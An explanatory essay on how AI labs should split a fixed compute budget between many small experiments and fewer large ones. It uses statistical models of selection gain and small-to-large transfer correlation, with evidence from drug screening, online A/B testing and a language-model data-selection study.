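# How many machine learning experiments to run, and how large, when small runs can mislead

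## What is being divided when a lab plans its experiments?

A machine learning experiment is a training run done to learn something, not to produce a model that anyone will use. Modern AI models are neural networks, which are large sets of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes these numbers step by step until the network does well at some task. In pretraining, the first stage for a language model, that task is predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. Theory offers only loose guidance on which design or text will work best, so researchers run experiments to find out. Experiments take computing power, or compute, and a lab (a company or group that builds such models) has a limited amount at any time. It can use that compute for many small experiments or a few large ones. Small experiments need less compute, but a change that helps a small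 model may do nothing for a large one, or may harm it.

### Experiments, frontier runs and proxy runs

Most experiments are comparisons. In an ablation, researchers remove or alter one part of a model or its training recipe, train again, and measure how much the result changes. In a data comparison, they keep the model the same and change the training text, for instance by adding more computer code. In a hyperparameter sweep, they train the same model many times under different settings and keep the best. These settings are chosen before training begins and include the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step. Reinforcement learning trials start from a pretrained model. The model attempts tasks such as maths problems, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers might vary the tasks, the scoring rule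 or the method of updating the model.

These experiments help a lab prepare for frontier runs, which are training runs at the size of its largest current model. A lab can do only a few of them. In Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, a researcher at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, says that useful experimental results go up to the people who decide on the big training runs, to reduce uncertainty before they commit the compute. A proxy run is a smaller run that researchers use to predict what would happen in a frontier run.

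### How researchers count compute

Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Researchers prefer FLOPs to hours or dollars because the count depends on the model and the data and hardly at all on the hardware. A newer chip finishes the same run sooner, and lower rental prices make it cheaper, but the number of operations stays the same.

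For pretraining there is a simple rule, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use throughout:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the sum of the operations in the two parts of a training step. When the network makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. Then working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or 4 more.

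By this rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on a tenth of the tokens, needs 6 × 10²² FLOP, a hundredth as much. Researchers normally shrink both together because Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in an influential 2022 paper that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Compute therefore falls with the square of model size, and the smallest models need very little. Lourie and colleagues train models of 4 million parameters in under an hour on a single chip.

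In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) convert FLOP into dollars by dividing by the number of operations a chip actually performs in an hour and multiplying by the hourly rent. If a chip of the kind they consider runs at a quarter of its peak speed and costs $2 an hour, both within the ranges they assume, the larger run above costs about $13.5 million and the smaller one about $135,000.

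The rule fits reinforcement learning less well because the model has to generate text before it can learn from it. This takes a good part of the compute, and the formula leaves it out.

### The budget

Write C for the compute that a lab has set aside for experiments, and s for the size of one experiment, both measured in frontier runs. If all experiments are the same size, the number of them, n, obeys

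n × s = C

Suppose the budget equals ten frontier runs, so that C = 10, and the frontier run is the 100-billion-parameter model from before.

| Experiment size s | Parameters | Tokens | Number of experiments n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 10 trillion | 10 |
| 1/100 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 1,000 |
| 1/10,000 | 1 billion | 100 billion | 100,000 |

Every row uses the same amount of compute. Ten experiments at full size would give very reliable answers about ten ideas, while a hundred thousand at the smallest size would cover nearly every idea anyone has, but the answers might not be reliable. The best row depends on how quickly reliability falls as s shrinks, and choosing it can be written as an optimisation problem. The equation simplifies what happens in a real lab, where jobs crash, chips sit idle between runs and experiments come in all sizes.

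### How much compute goes to experiments

A budget of ten frontier runs may sound extravagant. It is probably not far off.

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI. Its figures for OpenAI in 2024 start from press reports on documents that the company had shown to investors. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but the $1 billion was only one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion and the total for research and development (R&D) $5 billion. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs, which directly produced the released models. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of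 those ranges gives roughly $400 million, and Epoch AI's estimate for all the final runs together was about $500 million.

So about a tenth of the R&D compute went into models that the public saw. The other $4.5 billion would have paid for about eleven more runs the size of GPT-4.5, though the ranges are so wide that the true number could be much lower or higher.

The OpenAI figure is limited evidence because it covers one company in one year, and it is partly based on spending projections for the last quarter of 2024. Denain and Wu were able to add two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, because both disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI, though the MiniMax figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for a single video model.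 *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists a similar estimate for OLMo 3, an openly documented family of language models. The agreement is fairly reassuring because the companies differ enormously in size (OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute, MiniMax $141 million).

Spending outside final runs covers more than experiments. It also includes synthetic data, which is text that models generate for other models to train on, and models that the company trained but never released. Cunningham and colleagues note that nobody outside the labs knows the mix, so nine-tenths is best treated as a ceiling on the share of R&D spending that went to experiments at OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu add that they measure dollars, not FLOP. Experimental work keeps chips less busy than a final run does, so its share of the arithmetic is probably smaller than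 its share of the spending.

More recent figures show how much compute goes to R&D as a whole but not how the labs divide it. OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between R&D and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic's IPO filing shows $8.95 billion of compute and infrastructure spending in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least 66% of that went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The filing does not separate training from research, so applying OpenAI's old ratio to it would be a guess. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish more on this, and includes compute allocation as one of its three public measures.

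### Two ways for a small run to mislead

The first problem is luck. Training the same model twice with the same recipe gives slightly different results, because the parameters start from random values and the text usually arrives in a different order. Averaging repeated runs reduces this run-to-run noise. Suppose an idea improves a test score by half a point, but the measured gain varies by about one point between repeats. The idea will appear harmful nearly a third of the time in a single comparison, but only about 2% of the time in the average of sixteen.

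Scale mismatch is a separate problem, in which an idea's effect really differs between small models and frontier models. Suppose the idea gains half a point in a model with 1 billion parameters and loses half a point in one with 100 billion. Repeating the small comparison, whether sixteen times or sixteen thousand, only makes the lab more confident in the half-point gain, which is correct for the small model but wrong for a decision about the large one. Larger runs help, as does a series of runs at increasing sizes that shows how the effect is changing.

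The two problems call for opposite uses of the budget. If noise were the only problem, a lab could run every experiment small and repeat it. The reason to run larger experiments is the mismatch between small-run and large-run results.

It can be hard to tell which problem one has, and poor tuning makes it harder. Lourie and colleagues trained models with randomly chosen hyperparameters and found that 7.9% came close to the best achievable result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A comparison of small models that tries only a few settings on each side may therefore mostly reflect which side happened to get good ones. The result can look exactly like scale mismatch, but a more thorough sweep at the same small size would correct it.

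This sort of confusion has already misled the field. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded from their experiments that parameters should grow much faster than data. Lourie and colleagues recount that the language models that followed were under-trained, meaning they were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. The 2022 result that parameters and data should grow equally overturned that advice. Later work traced the disagreement to details such as how to count parameters and how to tune each size of model. These details matter most when the models are small.

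### What researchers expect from smaller experiments

How far could a lab replace large experiments with small ones? Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) put a version of this question to five current or former researchers at leading AI companies in March 2024. The interviewers described a company where 30 AI copies replace each employee and each copy thinks 30 times as fast, so mental labour increases 900-fold while compute grows only at its usual rate. Most of the five named the time experiments take to run as the main limit on progress. One said this was already true, because a backlog of jobs was waiting for chips.

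The interviewers then asked what the company would gain if the AI workers used their spare thinking time to run experiments at smaller scale wherever possible. Most of the answers were about how much faster the experimental part of a project would go. One researcher said 5%, and another said 15 to 20%. A third expected a larger gain than from eliminating every bug, which they put at 1.5 to 2 times. A fourth said it "massively speeds things up", and a fifth said 10 times.

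These answers vary widely for people in the same line of work. Some of the variation may come from different readings of a hypothetical question, but some looks like real disagreement over how often small-scale results hold at larger scale. One interviewee gave two examples of techniques that may fail at small scale but work at large scale: generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images by pitting one network against another, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The second works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a lab that had tested it only on the early models could have dropped a method that later became standard. The same researcher thought that finding the smallest size that still gives most of the information would reduce the problem.

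The interviews cannot settle any question, because they covered only five people from the interviewers' own professional networks, and Forethought says these people probably lean towards expecting fast progress. The interviews are useful mainly for showing that experienced researchers disagreed about how useful small experiments are.

### When researchers multiply faster than chips

Until recently, running a hundred thousand tiny experiments was impractical because someone had to write the code. Forethought's interviewees said that coding time, more than compute, usually limits small experiments. AI systems that write and launch experiments loosen that limit. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research already used about 12% of its AI R&D compute in one week of July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026).

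The number of chips is also growing quickly, but factories and money limit the rate. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of about 3.3 times a year in the total stock of AI chips. The leading labs have done somewhat better. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports the same growth rate for Anthropic's spending on compute. They did this partly by taking a larger share of the world's supply, which cannot go on indefinitely. Automated researchers are software, so a lab can copy them as fast as it can find chips to run them on. If their number grew 30-fold in a year while experiment compute grew 4-fold, each would have about an eighth of the compute that a researcher had before. They would have to run smaller experiments, run fewer of them, or wait.

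It is unclear whether this is already slowing anyone down. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked for signs of it in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, mostly because of AI, and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that Anthropic would have had good reason to expand its R&D compute alongside its AI labour, and that counting this expansion brings AI's share of the speed-up below half. In his view,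 researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and compute is useful only when researchers have experiments worth running. How much compute limits researchers depends a good deal on how small a useful experiment can be, and on whether that size increases as frontier models grow, which is disputed.

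## How many experiments should a fixed budget buy, and how large should each be?

If a lab makes its experiments ten times smaller, it can test ten times as many ideas. The best idea in a larger group is usually better, but smaller runs make it harder to spot. A simple statistical model shows how these two effects trade off, and what a lab would need to know to choose the number and size of its experiments well.

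### Choosing one winner

Suppose that a lab can adopt only one of its ideas for improving its next frontier run, such as one of many candidate mixes of training text. An idea's true gain is the improvement it would bring in that run. Assume that these gains follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of τ. About two-thirds of the ideas would then change the result by less than τ in either direction, and only about 2% would improve it by more than 2τ.

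The lab does not know the true gains, so it tests each idea once at size s and adopts the one with the largest measured gain. How well this works depends on the transfer correlation ρ(s), the correlation between the gains measured at size s and the true gains. A value of 1 means that the experiments rank every idea correctly, and 0 means that the lab's choice is no better than a random one.

The budget buys n = C/s experiments, so n ideas compete. Dividing every measured gain by the standard deviation of the whole group makes each one a draw from a standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1). The selection gain, m(n), is the expected value of the largest of n such draws, and it measures how far ahead of the average the best-looking idea will be. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, gives the expected distance between the largest and smallest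 draws as 3.078 for ten draws and 5.015 for a hundred. The bell curve is symmetric, so m(n) is half of that distance, or 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred. The same calculation gives 3.24 for a thousand draws and 3.85 for ten thousand. Each tenfold increase in the number of ideas adds less to m(n) than the one before.

The winner's lead is partly real and partly an accident of the test. If true and measured gains are both normal, an idea that measures z standard deviations above average has an expected true gain of τ × ρ × z. With ρ = 0.5, an idea that looks three standard deviations better than average is probably only about one and a half better in the frontier run. Putting the pieces together gives:

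expected gain = τ × ρ(s) × m(C/s)

Smaller experiments raise m and lower ρ. If the average idea is slightly harmful instead of neutral, the expected gain falls by the same amount at every experiment size, so the best size does not change as long as the lab still adopts one idea.

To find that size, imagine making every experiment 1% larger. The lab can then test about 1% fewer ideas. The change is worthwhile if ρ rises by a larger percentage than m falls. For large n, m(n) grows roughly as √(2 ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm, and a 1% cut in n lowers it by about 1/(2 ln n) percent. So at the best size:

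percentage rise in ρ per 1% increase in s ≈ 1/(2 ln n)

For a thousand ideas, the right-hand side is about 0.07, so the lab should keep enlarging its experiments as long as each extra 1% of size raises the correlation by more than about 0.07%. This threshold is approximate because the square-root formula is inaccurate at realistic numbers of draws (for a hundred draws it gives 3.03, when the correct value is 2.51). The exact threshold is nearer 0.09%. Both thresholds are low because losing a few ideas from a long list barely reduces the expected value of the best one.

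### An example with four sizes

The budget in this example is one frontier run, C = 1, which might be the share of a larger budget that a lab sets aside for one decision. The correlations in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how the calculation works. The next section covers measured values.

| Experiment size | Number of ideas n | Assumed ρ | m(n) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
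| 0.01% of a frontier run | 10,000 | 0.30 | 3.85 | 1.16 τ |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.50 | 3.24 | 1.62 τ |
| 1% | 100 | 0.70 | 2.51 | 1.76 τ |
| 10% | 10 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 1.31 τ |

The best choice is a hundred experiments, each at 1% of a frontier run. If τ is a 2% saving in training compute, the lab can expect its chosen idea to save about 3.5%. Spending the whole budget on one full-size experiment has an expected gain of zero, because the lab would learn a lot about one idea but have no others to choose from.

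Increasing each experiment's share of the budget from 0.01% to 0.1% raises the correlation by 67% and lowers the selection gain by only 16%. Going from 0.1% to 1% raises the correlation by 40% and lowers the selection gain by 23%. Going from 1% to 10% does more harm than good. The correlation rises by 21%, but the selection gain drops by 39% because ten ideas are unlikely to include a very good one.

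In this example, running experiments ten times too small loses about 8% of the best achievable gain, while running them ten times too large loses about 25%.

Other assumptions can move the answer to either end of the table. Here the budget is still one frontier run.

| Assumed ρ at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% | Expected gains, in units of τ | Best size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 | 2.31, 2.27, 2.01, 1.39 | 0.01% |
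| 0.10, 0.30, 0.60, 0.85 | 0.39, 0.97, 1.50, 1.31 | 1% |
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.80 | 0.19, 0.32, 0.75, 1.23 | 10% |

In the top row, even tiny experiments are decent guides, so the lab should run as many as possible. In the bottom row, experiments smaller than a tenth of a frontier run are almost useless, so the lab does better with ten of that size than with ten thousand much smaller ones. The best size depends on how quickly the correlation rises with size, not on its overall level. If every correlation in the original example were half as large, the lab would gain half as much but should still choose 1%.

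The best size also depends on the budget. With the original correlations and a budget of ten frontier runs, close to the rough estimate for OpenAI in 2024, the gains become 1.32, 1.93, 2.27 and 2.13 τ. The best size is still 1%, but 10% is now only slightly worse. The best size rises to 10% with a hundred frontier runs and falls to 0.1% with a tenth of a run. Across that range, the budget grows a thousandfold and the best size a hundredfold, but the best number of ideas grows only tenfold, from 100 to 1,000. A lab that has already tested a thousand ideas gains little from testing another thousand, so most of any extra compute should go towards testing ideas better. This advice assumes that the lab adopts only one idea from each round, and it changes if the lab can adopt several.

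### Why the most information does not give the best choice

Another way to judge a set of experiments is to ask how much they teach in total. Information theory measures this in bits. When the measured and true gains are both normal, one experiment gives

−½ × log₂(1 − ρ²) bits

about the true gain of the idea it tests. One bit halves the standard deviation of what the lab still does not know about that idea. If each experiment tests a different idea, the bits add up.

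| Experiment size | Bits per experiment | Total bits | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.07 | 680 | 1.16 τ |
| 0.1% | 0.21 | 207 | 1.62 τ |
| 1% | 0.49 | 49 | 1.76 τ |
| 10% | 0.92 | 9 | 1.31 τ |

By this measure, the smallest experiments provide about fourteen times as many bits as the 1% experiments, but they lead to a worse choice.

The 680 bits are spread across ten thousand ideas, and the lab will use only one. Each small experiment reduces the uncertainty about its idea by about 5%, compared with 29% for an experiment at 1%. Most of the bits are about mediocre ideas that the lab was never going to adopt, but they count as much toward the total as bits about the leading candidates. When the lab picks its winner from the ten thousand, it has about an 11% chance of picking an idea that would make the frontier run worse. With a hundred experiments at 1%, that chance is about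 1%.

The two measures also differ in how much the correlation must rise to justify a larger run. The information from a weak test is roughly proportional to ρ², so a run ten times larger must have a correlation about 3.2 times as high to give as many bits for the same compute. To improve the choice of a winner, the correlation needs to be only 1.19 to 1.63 times as high, depending on the step in the table. A lab that tried to maximise bits would therefore nearly always make its experiments too small.

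Total information matters more when every result helps to predict the others. For instance, researchers might fit one curve to all their runs to learn how the best learning rate changes with model size. Even then, many small runs may be a poor use of most of the budget. Lourie and colleagues work out how to split compute among model sizes to minimize the error when they extend a fitted trend to a larger model. In their example, each model is four times the size of the one before. The smallest gets the most runs, but the largest gets the most compute because the point nearest the target most affects the prediction.

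### Repeating a test or trying another idea

So far each idea has had one test. A lab could instead test fewer ideas and average several runs of each, which reduces run-to-run noise but not scale mismatch. The effect on the correlation is:

ρ with k repeats = ρ_max / √(1 + v/k)

Here v is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the ideas' real effects at that size (the variance is the square of the standard deviation). As k grows, the fraction under the root shrinks towards zero and the correlation approaches its ceiling, ρ_max, which is the correlation between an idea's real effects in a small model and in the frontier model.

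Two hypothetical labs each have a budget of C = 1 and run experiments at 0.1% of a frontier run, and a single test gives a correlation of 0.5 at both. At the first, half the variance in measured gains is noise, and the ceiling is 0.71. At the second, less than a tenth of the variance is noise and the ceiling is 0.52, so nearly all the error comes from scale mismatch.

| Tests per idea | Number of ideas | Gain at the noisy lab | Gain at the lab with scale mismatch |
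|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.62 τ | 1.62 τ |
| 2 | 500 | 1.75 τ | 1.55 τ |
| 4 | 250 | 1.78 τ | 1.45 τ |
| 10 | 100 | 1.69 τ | 1.30 τ |

The noisy lab should test each idea about four times, which raises its gain slightly above what single tests at 1% gave in the original example. The other lab should test each idea only once, because each repeat uses compute that could have tested a new idea. For a lab that starts with a thousand ideas, testing all of them twice is worth the compute only if noise makes up more than about a quarter of the variance in measured gains. Repeating only the most promising tests would use less compute, which is a reason to run experiments in stages.

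A lab can find out how noisy its tests are by repeating some of them, but to find the ceiling it needs larger runs of at least some ideas, including a few that did badly when small.

Some evidence suggests that scale mismatch can be larger than noise. *Predictable Scaling* (2026) compares small and large versions of an industrial ranking model, the kind of system that orders items in a feed. For two measures of how often users click, predictions taken directly from the small version missed by an average of 2.15 and 1.75 times the noise floor. For a measure of how often users then complete an action such as a purchase, the error was 0.95 times the floor, so noise alone could explain it. A statistical correction based on Gaussian processes, a flexible method of fitting curves, reduced the errors on the two click measures by 67% and 57%, to below the floor. At least some of the mismatch was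 therefore predictable, and a lab that can correct for it can spend less than it would on larger runs. These results cover only seven ideas, and a ranking model is quite different from a language model.

Some of what looks like mismatch may be the tuning problem described earlier. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports that researchers comparing training datasets typically train a small model on each one with the same fixed hyperparameters, then rank the datasets by the results. But *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that the best learning rate usually falls as models grow. Repeated runs at one fixed learning rate will keep favouring whichever dataset suits that rate.

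*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* also describes a success, in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of the compute. Predicting one model's performance is easier than choosing between ideas, though. Most such forecasts concern the average error in predicting text, which changes smoothly as models and datasets grow. Even a forecast very close to the final value can be too rough to distinguish two recipes that differ by a fraction of a percent.

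### What drug screening adds

Drug developers have faced a similar choice for decades. They use cheap laboratory tests to screen large numbers of molecules for the few that will work in patients. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) asked why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though the tools improved enormously. By one estimate they quote, the number of molecules a chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s.

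Their model is close to the one above. Each molecule has a test score and a true result in patients, both normally distributed, and they call the correlation between the two predictive validity. But they measure success by counting how many of the molecules that pass the test are truly good enough, meaning in the top 1% of all candidates or, in a harder case, the top 0.001%.

Over much of the range that Scannell and Bosley examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 helped more than testing ten times as many molecules. In some cases it could make up for testing only a hundredth as many. When the correlation was very low, testing thousands of times more molecules hardly helped at all. They suspect that many people in drug discovery would consider a difference of 0.1 too small to notice.

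The model of a single winner gives a milder version of the same result. Going from 1,000 ideas to 10,000 increases the expected gain by 19%. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 increases it by 20%, and raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.4 increases it by 33%. The effect is stronger for drugs because a molecule that is merely better than average will fail, whereas an idea that makes training slightly cheaper is still worth having.

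Scannell and Bosley distinguish predictive validity from reliability, which is whether a repeated test gives the same answer. Scale mismatch differs from run-to-run noise in a similar way.

They also studied the use of several tests in a row. In one comparison, developers using a single test with a correlation of 0.9 needed 14 molecules for each true success. With three successive tests with correlations of 0.6, they needed 70, and a larger share of the molecules that passed were failures. Adding a test can make the final selection worse if the new test mostly agrees with the earlier one and is a poor guide to the result in patients. For an AI lab, this suggests that a second kind of small experiment is most useful when it goes wrong for different reasons from the first.

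Scannell and Bosley varied the correlations in the drug model as inputs, and they note that developers will never directly measure most of the real ones. They hypothesize that the industry declined because good tests lead to good treatments, after which researchers move on to diseases with worse tests. The arithmetic is sound whether or not this explanation is right, but a lab cannot use it to find its own correlations.

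AI labs have a similar blind spot, because they rarely try rejected ideas at frontier size and so don't learn which good ones their small experiments missed. But they have an advantage over drug developers in that they can test ideas at 1% and then 10% of frontier size to see whether the ranking holds. Drug developers can't bridge the gap between mice and patients by testing in gradually larger animals.

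### When a few ideas are worth far more than the rest

If gains follow a bell curve, a one-in-a-thousand idea has a gain of about 3.1τ, and a one-in-a-million idea has only about 4.8τ. If a few ideas are instead worth tens or hundreds of times more than a typical one, missing them means losing a much larger gain, so the case for testing many ideas is stronger.

Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, studied this problem for online companies. In an A/B test, a company shows a change to some users and compares their behaviour with that of users who do not see it. Users are the limited resource, much as compute is for an AI lab. A company can follow a "big" strategy of running a few tests with many users each, or a "lean" strategy of running many small tests. Azevedo and colleagues found that the big strategy is better if very large effects are rare enough, and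 the lean one is better if the distribution of effects has very fat tails, meaning that outliers are relatively common.

*A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), a preliminary version of the paper, explains when many small tests are better than a few large ones. Suppose that the chance of an effect larger than x is proportional to x^(−α) when x is large, so a smaller α means a fatter tail. With u users in a test, the typical error is proportional to 1/√u, and the company can confidently detect only effects several times larger than that. The total value of the effects above this threshold grows as u^((α−1)/2).

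If α is below 3, the exponent is below 1, and doubling the users in a test less than doubles its value, so the company does better to test a second idea with the extra users. Even a rough test will reveal the few enormous successes that provide most of the value. If α is above 3, a very small test is almost worthless because it can hardly change the company's mind, and doubling its size more than doubles its value. The company should then concentrate its users on a few ideas, at least when it has few users to allocate.

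To see which case applied in practice, Azevedo and colleagues analysed almost 1,500 tests on Microsoft's Bing search engine, with an average of about 20 million users each. For Bing's main measure, the share of searches in which people found what they wanted, they estimate α at 1.15 in their draft, far below the dividing line. A test with 1 million users would have captured 75% of the value of one with 20 million. Testing 20% more ideas with the same total number of users would have raised the overall gain by 18.5%. But for two measures of how much people use Bing in the long run, they estimate α at about 4 and 3.8, which favours big tests. So even within one product, the answer depended on what the company was trying to improve. They warn against extending the Bing results to newer products or very different settings.

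The tail also changes the single-winner calculation. If true gains had a tail with α = 3, ten times as many ideas would make the largest gain about 2.2 times as large. With a bell curve, going from 100 ideas to 1,000 raises the largest gain by only 29%.

The A/B testing model leaves out scale mismatch, which determines whether the lean strategy suits AI experiments. A test with a million Bing users measures the same thing as a test with 20 million, only less precisely, whereas a small neural network is a different system from a frontier model. A very large gain will stand out from the noise in a small experiment only if the idea works in a small model at all. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the earlier example, might not have worked in one. If the most valuable ideas tend to work only in large models, fat tails become a reason to run larger experiments.

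Bing is a small example of this problem. In some areas, its engineers screened ideas with offline tests before trying them on users, and about 20% of ideas failed the screening. The draft reports that these offline tests seemed to be poor predictors of results with real users. Azevedo and colleagues therefore suggested testing more of the rejected ideas on the real product.

An AI lab could look for fat tails in its own records if it has tested enough ideas at large scale. Records of small runs alone would show the tail of small-scale effects, which may differ from the tail of large-scale effects. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) is a practical guide to using the results of many experiments to improve the estimate for each one.

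### When several winners can be combined

A lab must choose one mix of training text, but it can often combine a new learning-rate schedule, a change to the network and a better data filter. If their gains add up, finding many good ideas becomes more valuable than finding the best one.

Suppose the lab in the four-size example can adopt up to ten ideas instead of one. Its total expected gain is then about 10.1τ with experiments at 0.01% of a frontier run, 13.2τ at 0.1%, 12.1τ at 1% and 3.4τ at 10%, so the best size falls from 1% to 0.1%. The hundred ideas it can test at 1% are enough to find one good idea, but they include fewer than ten very good ones, so the lab has to accept some ordinary ideas or adopt fewer than ten.

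In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) study how large A/B tests should be when there is no limit on the number of winners. They fitted bell curves to the effects of past experiments at Netflix. They consider the case in which the average idea is neutral or slightly harmful, which they think realistic for mature products, and the company adopts every idea that it expects to be beneficial after seeing the test. Under these assumptions, the best test size is the one that gives the largest expected gain per user. Smaller tests provide too little evidence to overcome the company's initial doubts, and larger ones use more users for precision that rarely changes a decision.

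A lab that can combine winners should then use a larger budget mainly to test more ideas, and should make the tests larger only once it has run out of ideas. In the single-winner case, by contrast, most of the extra compute went into larger experiments.

As a rough illustration, suppose that an average idea makes the frontier run worse by τ, perhaps because it complicates the code and creates new ways for training to fail, and that the lab adopts every idea with a positive expected gain. With a budget of one frontier run, the total expected gain is about 0.34τ if each experiment uses 0.01% of the budget, 4.2τ at 0.1%, 2.4τ at 1% and 0.5τ at 10%. At 0.1%, the lab would adopt about 23 of its thousand ideas. Experiments at 0.01% do badly because they are so unreliable that the lab can hardly ever act on a good result. The more harmful the average idea is, the better larger experiments look relative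 to smaller ones.

Sudijono and colleagues conclude that Netflix and similar companies should test many more ideas with fewer users each, and accept weaker evidence than statistical significance usually requires. This conclusion leaves out the cost of running tests, which they say complicates the advice. The usual significance standard limits false positives without accounting for the value of the good ideas it rejects. As at Bing, a smaller Netflix test is only noisier, so their advice does not protect against small experiments that consistently favour the wrong ideas.

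All these totals assume that gains add up. Azevedo and colleagues make the same assumption and defend it for online products, where companies mostly run many tests in parallel and analyse each one separately. The assumption is riskier for model training, because two changes that fix the same weakness cannot both deliver their full gain, and a change to the network may need a different learning rate, which could undo the benefit of a third change. A lab that wanted to put 23 winners into a frontier run would first have to test them together, at a size large enough to trust, using compute from the same budget.

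## How well do small runs pick the best training data?

The transfer correlations in the examples so far were assumptions. To measure a real one, researchers must train every option at both a small size and the target size, then compare the two rankings. Some of the most thorough public examples of these measurements concern training data. Data choices suit a controlled test because researchers can change the text without changing the rest of the training recipe.

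### Twenty-five datasets at fourteen sizes

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 language models for *DataDecide* to find out how often small runs pick the right dataset. They trained one model for each combination of 25 datasets, 14 model sizes (from 4 million to 1 billion parameters) and three random seeds, which set a model's starting values and the order of its training text. Some of the datasets were public collections of web pages, such as C4 and FineWeb. Others were variants made by removing computer code, filtering more strictly for quality or blending two collections. Each model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter, or 100 billion tokens for the largest. The project took about 820,000 hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $1.6 million at $2 an hour.

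Magnusson and colleagues tested how well small models can be used to predict which dataset produces the better billion-parameter model. They scored the billion-parameter models on ten multiple-choice tests and averaged the results over the three seeds. Then, for each of the 300 possible pairs of datasets, they checked whether the same dataset came out ahead with the small models. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs where it did, and guessing would give 50%.

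Runs that trained models with 151.9 million parameters on 15 billion tokens gave the right answer for about 80% of the pairs. The target runs trained models with 1,177 million parameters on 100 billion tokens. At 6 operations per parameter per token, a small run uses 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and a target run uses 7.1 × 10²⁰, so each small run needs about 1.9% of the target compute.

Each tenfold increase in compute raised decision accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. It made little difference whether the compute went into a full run of a small model or part of a run of a larger one. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of training models of several sizes on each dataset and extending the trend, but none beat ranking the datasets at a single size with the same compute. However, ranking at a single small size will always be wrong about a dataset that does worse than another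 at small sizes but better at large ones. Magnusson and colleagues often saw the curves cross, though they found it hard to tell real crossings from noise.

### From decision accuracy to transfer correlation

The model in the previous section needs a correlation, and decision accuracy can supply one. Suppose that measured and true gains are both normal with correlation ρ. For two datasets picked at random, the measured difference and the true difference are then also normal with correlation ρ, and the small run names the right winner when both differences have the same sign. The chance of that is:

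decision accuracy = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

The formula comes from treating the two differences as an arrow's positions along two axes. The arrow points in a random direction, and the angle θ between the axes has cosine ρ. The positions have opposite signs with probability θ/π, and subtracting that from 1 gives the formula.

| Decision accuracy | Correlation ρ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.31 |
| 70% | 0.59 |
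| 80% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.95 |
| 95% | 0.99 |

An accuracy of 80% therefore corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81 at 2% of the target compute. This is a little better than the four-size example would imply, since it assumed correlations of 0.70 at 1% and 0.85 at 10%.

The best of 25 normal draws is on average 1.97 standard deviations above the mean, so a lab that tested all 25 datasets at full size and adopted the winner could expect a gain of 1.97τ. Testing them at 150 million parameters instead would give about 1.59τ. The 25 small runs together use about half the compute of one full-size run, so the lab would get about four-fifths of the gain using about a fiftieth of the compute.

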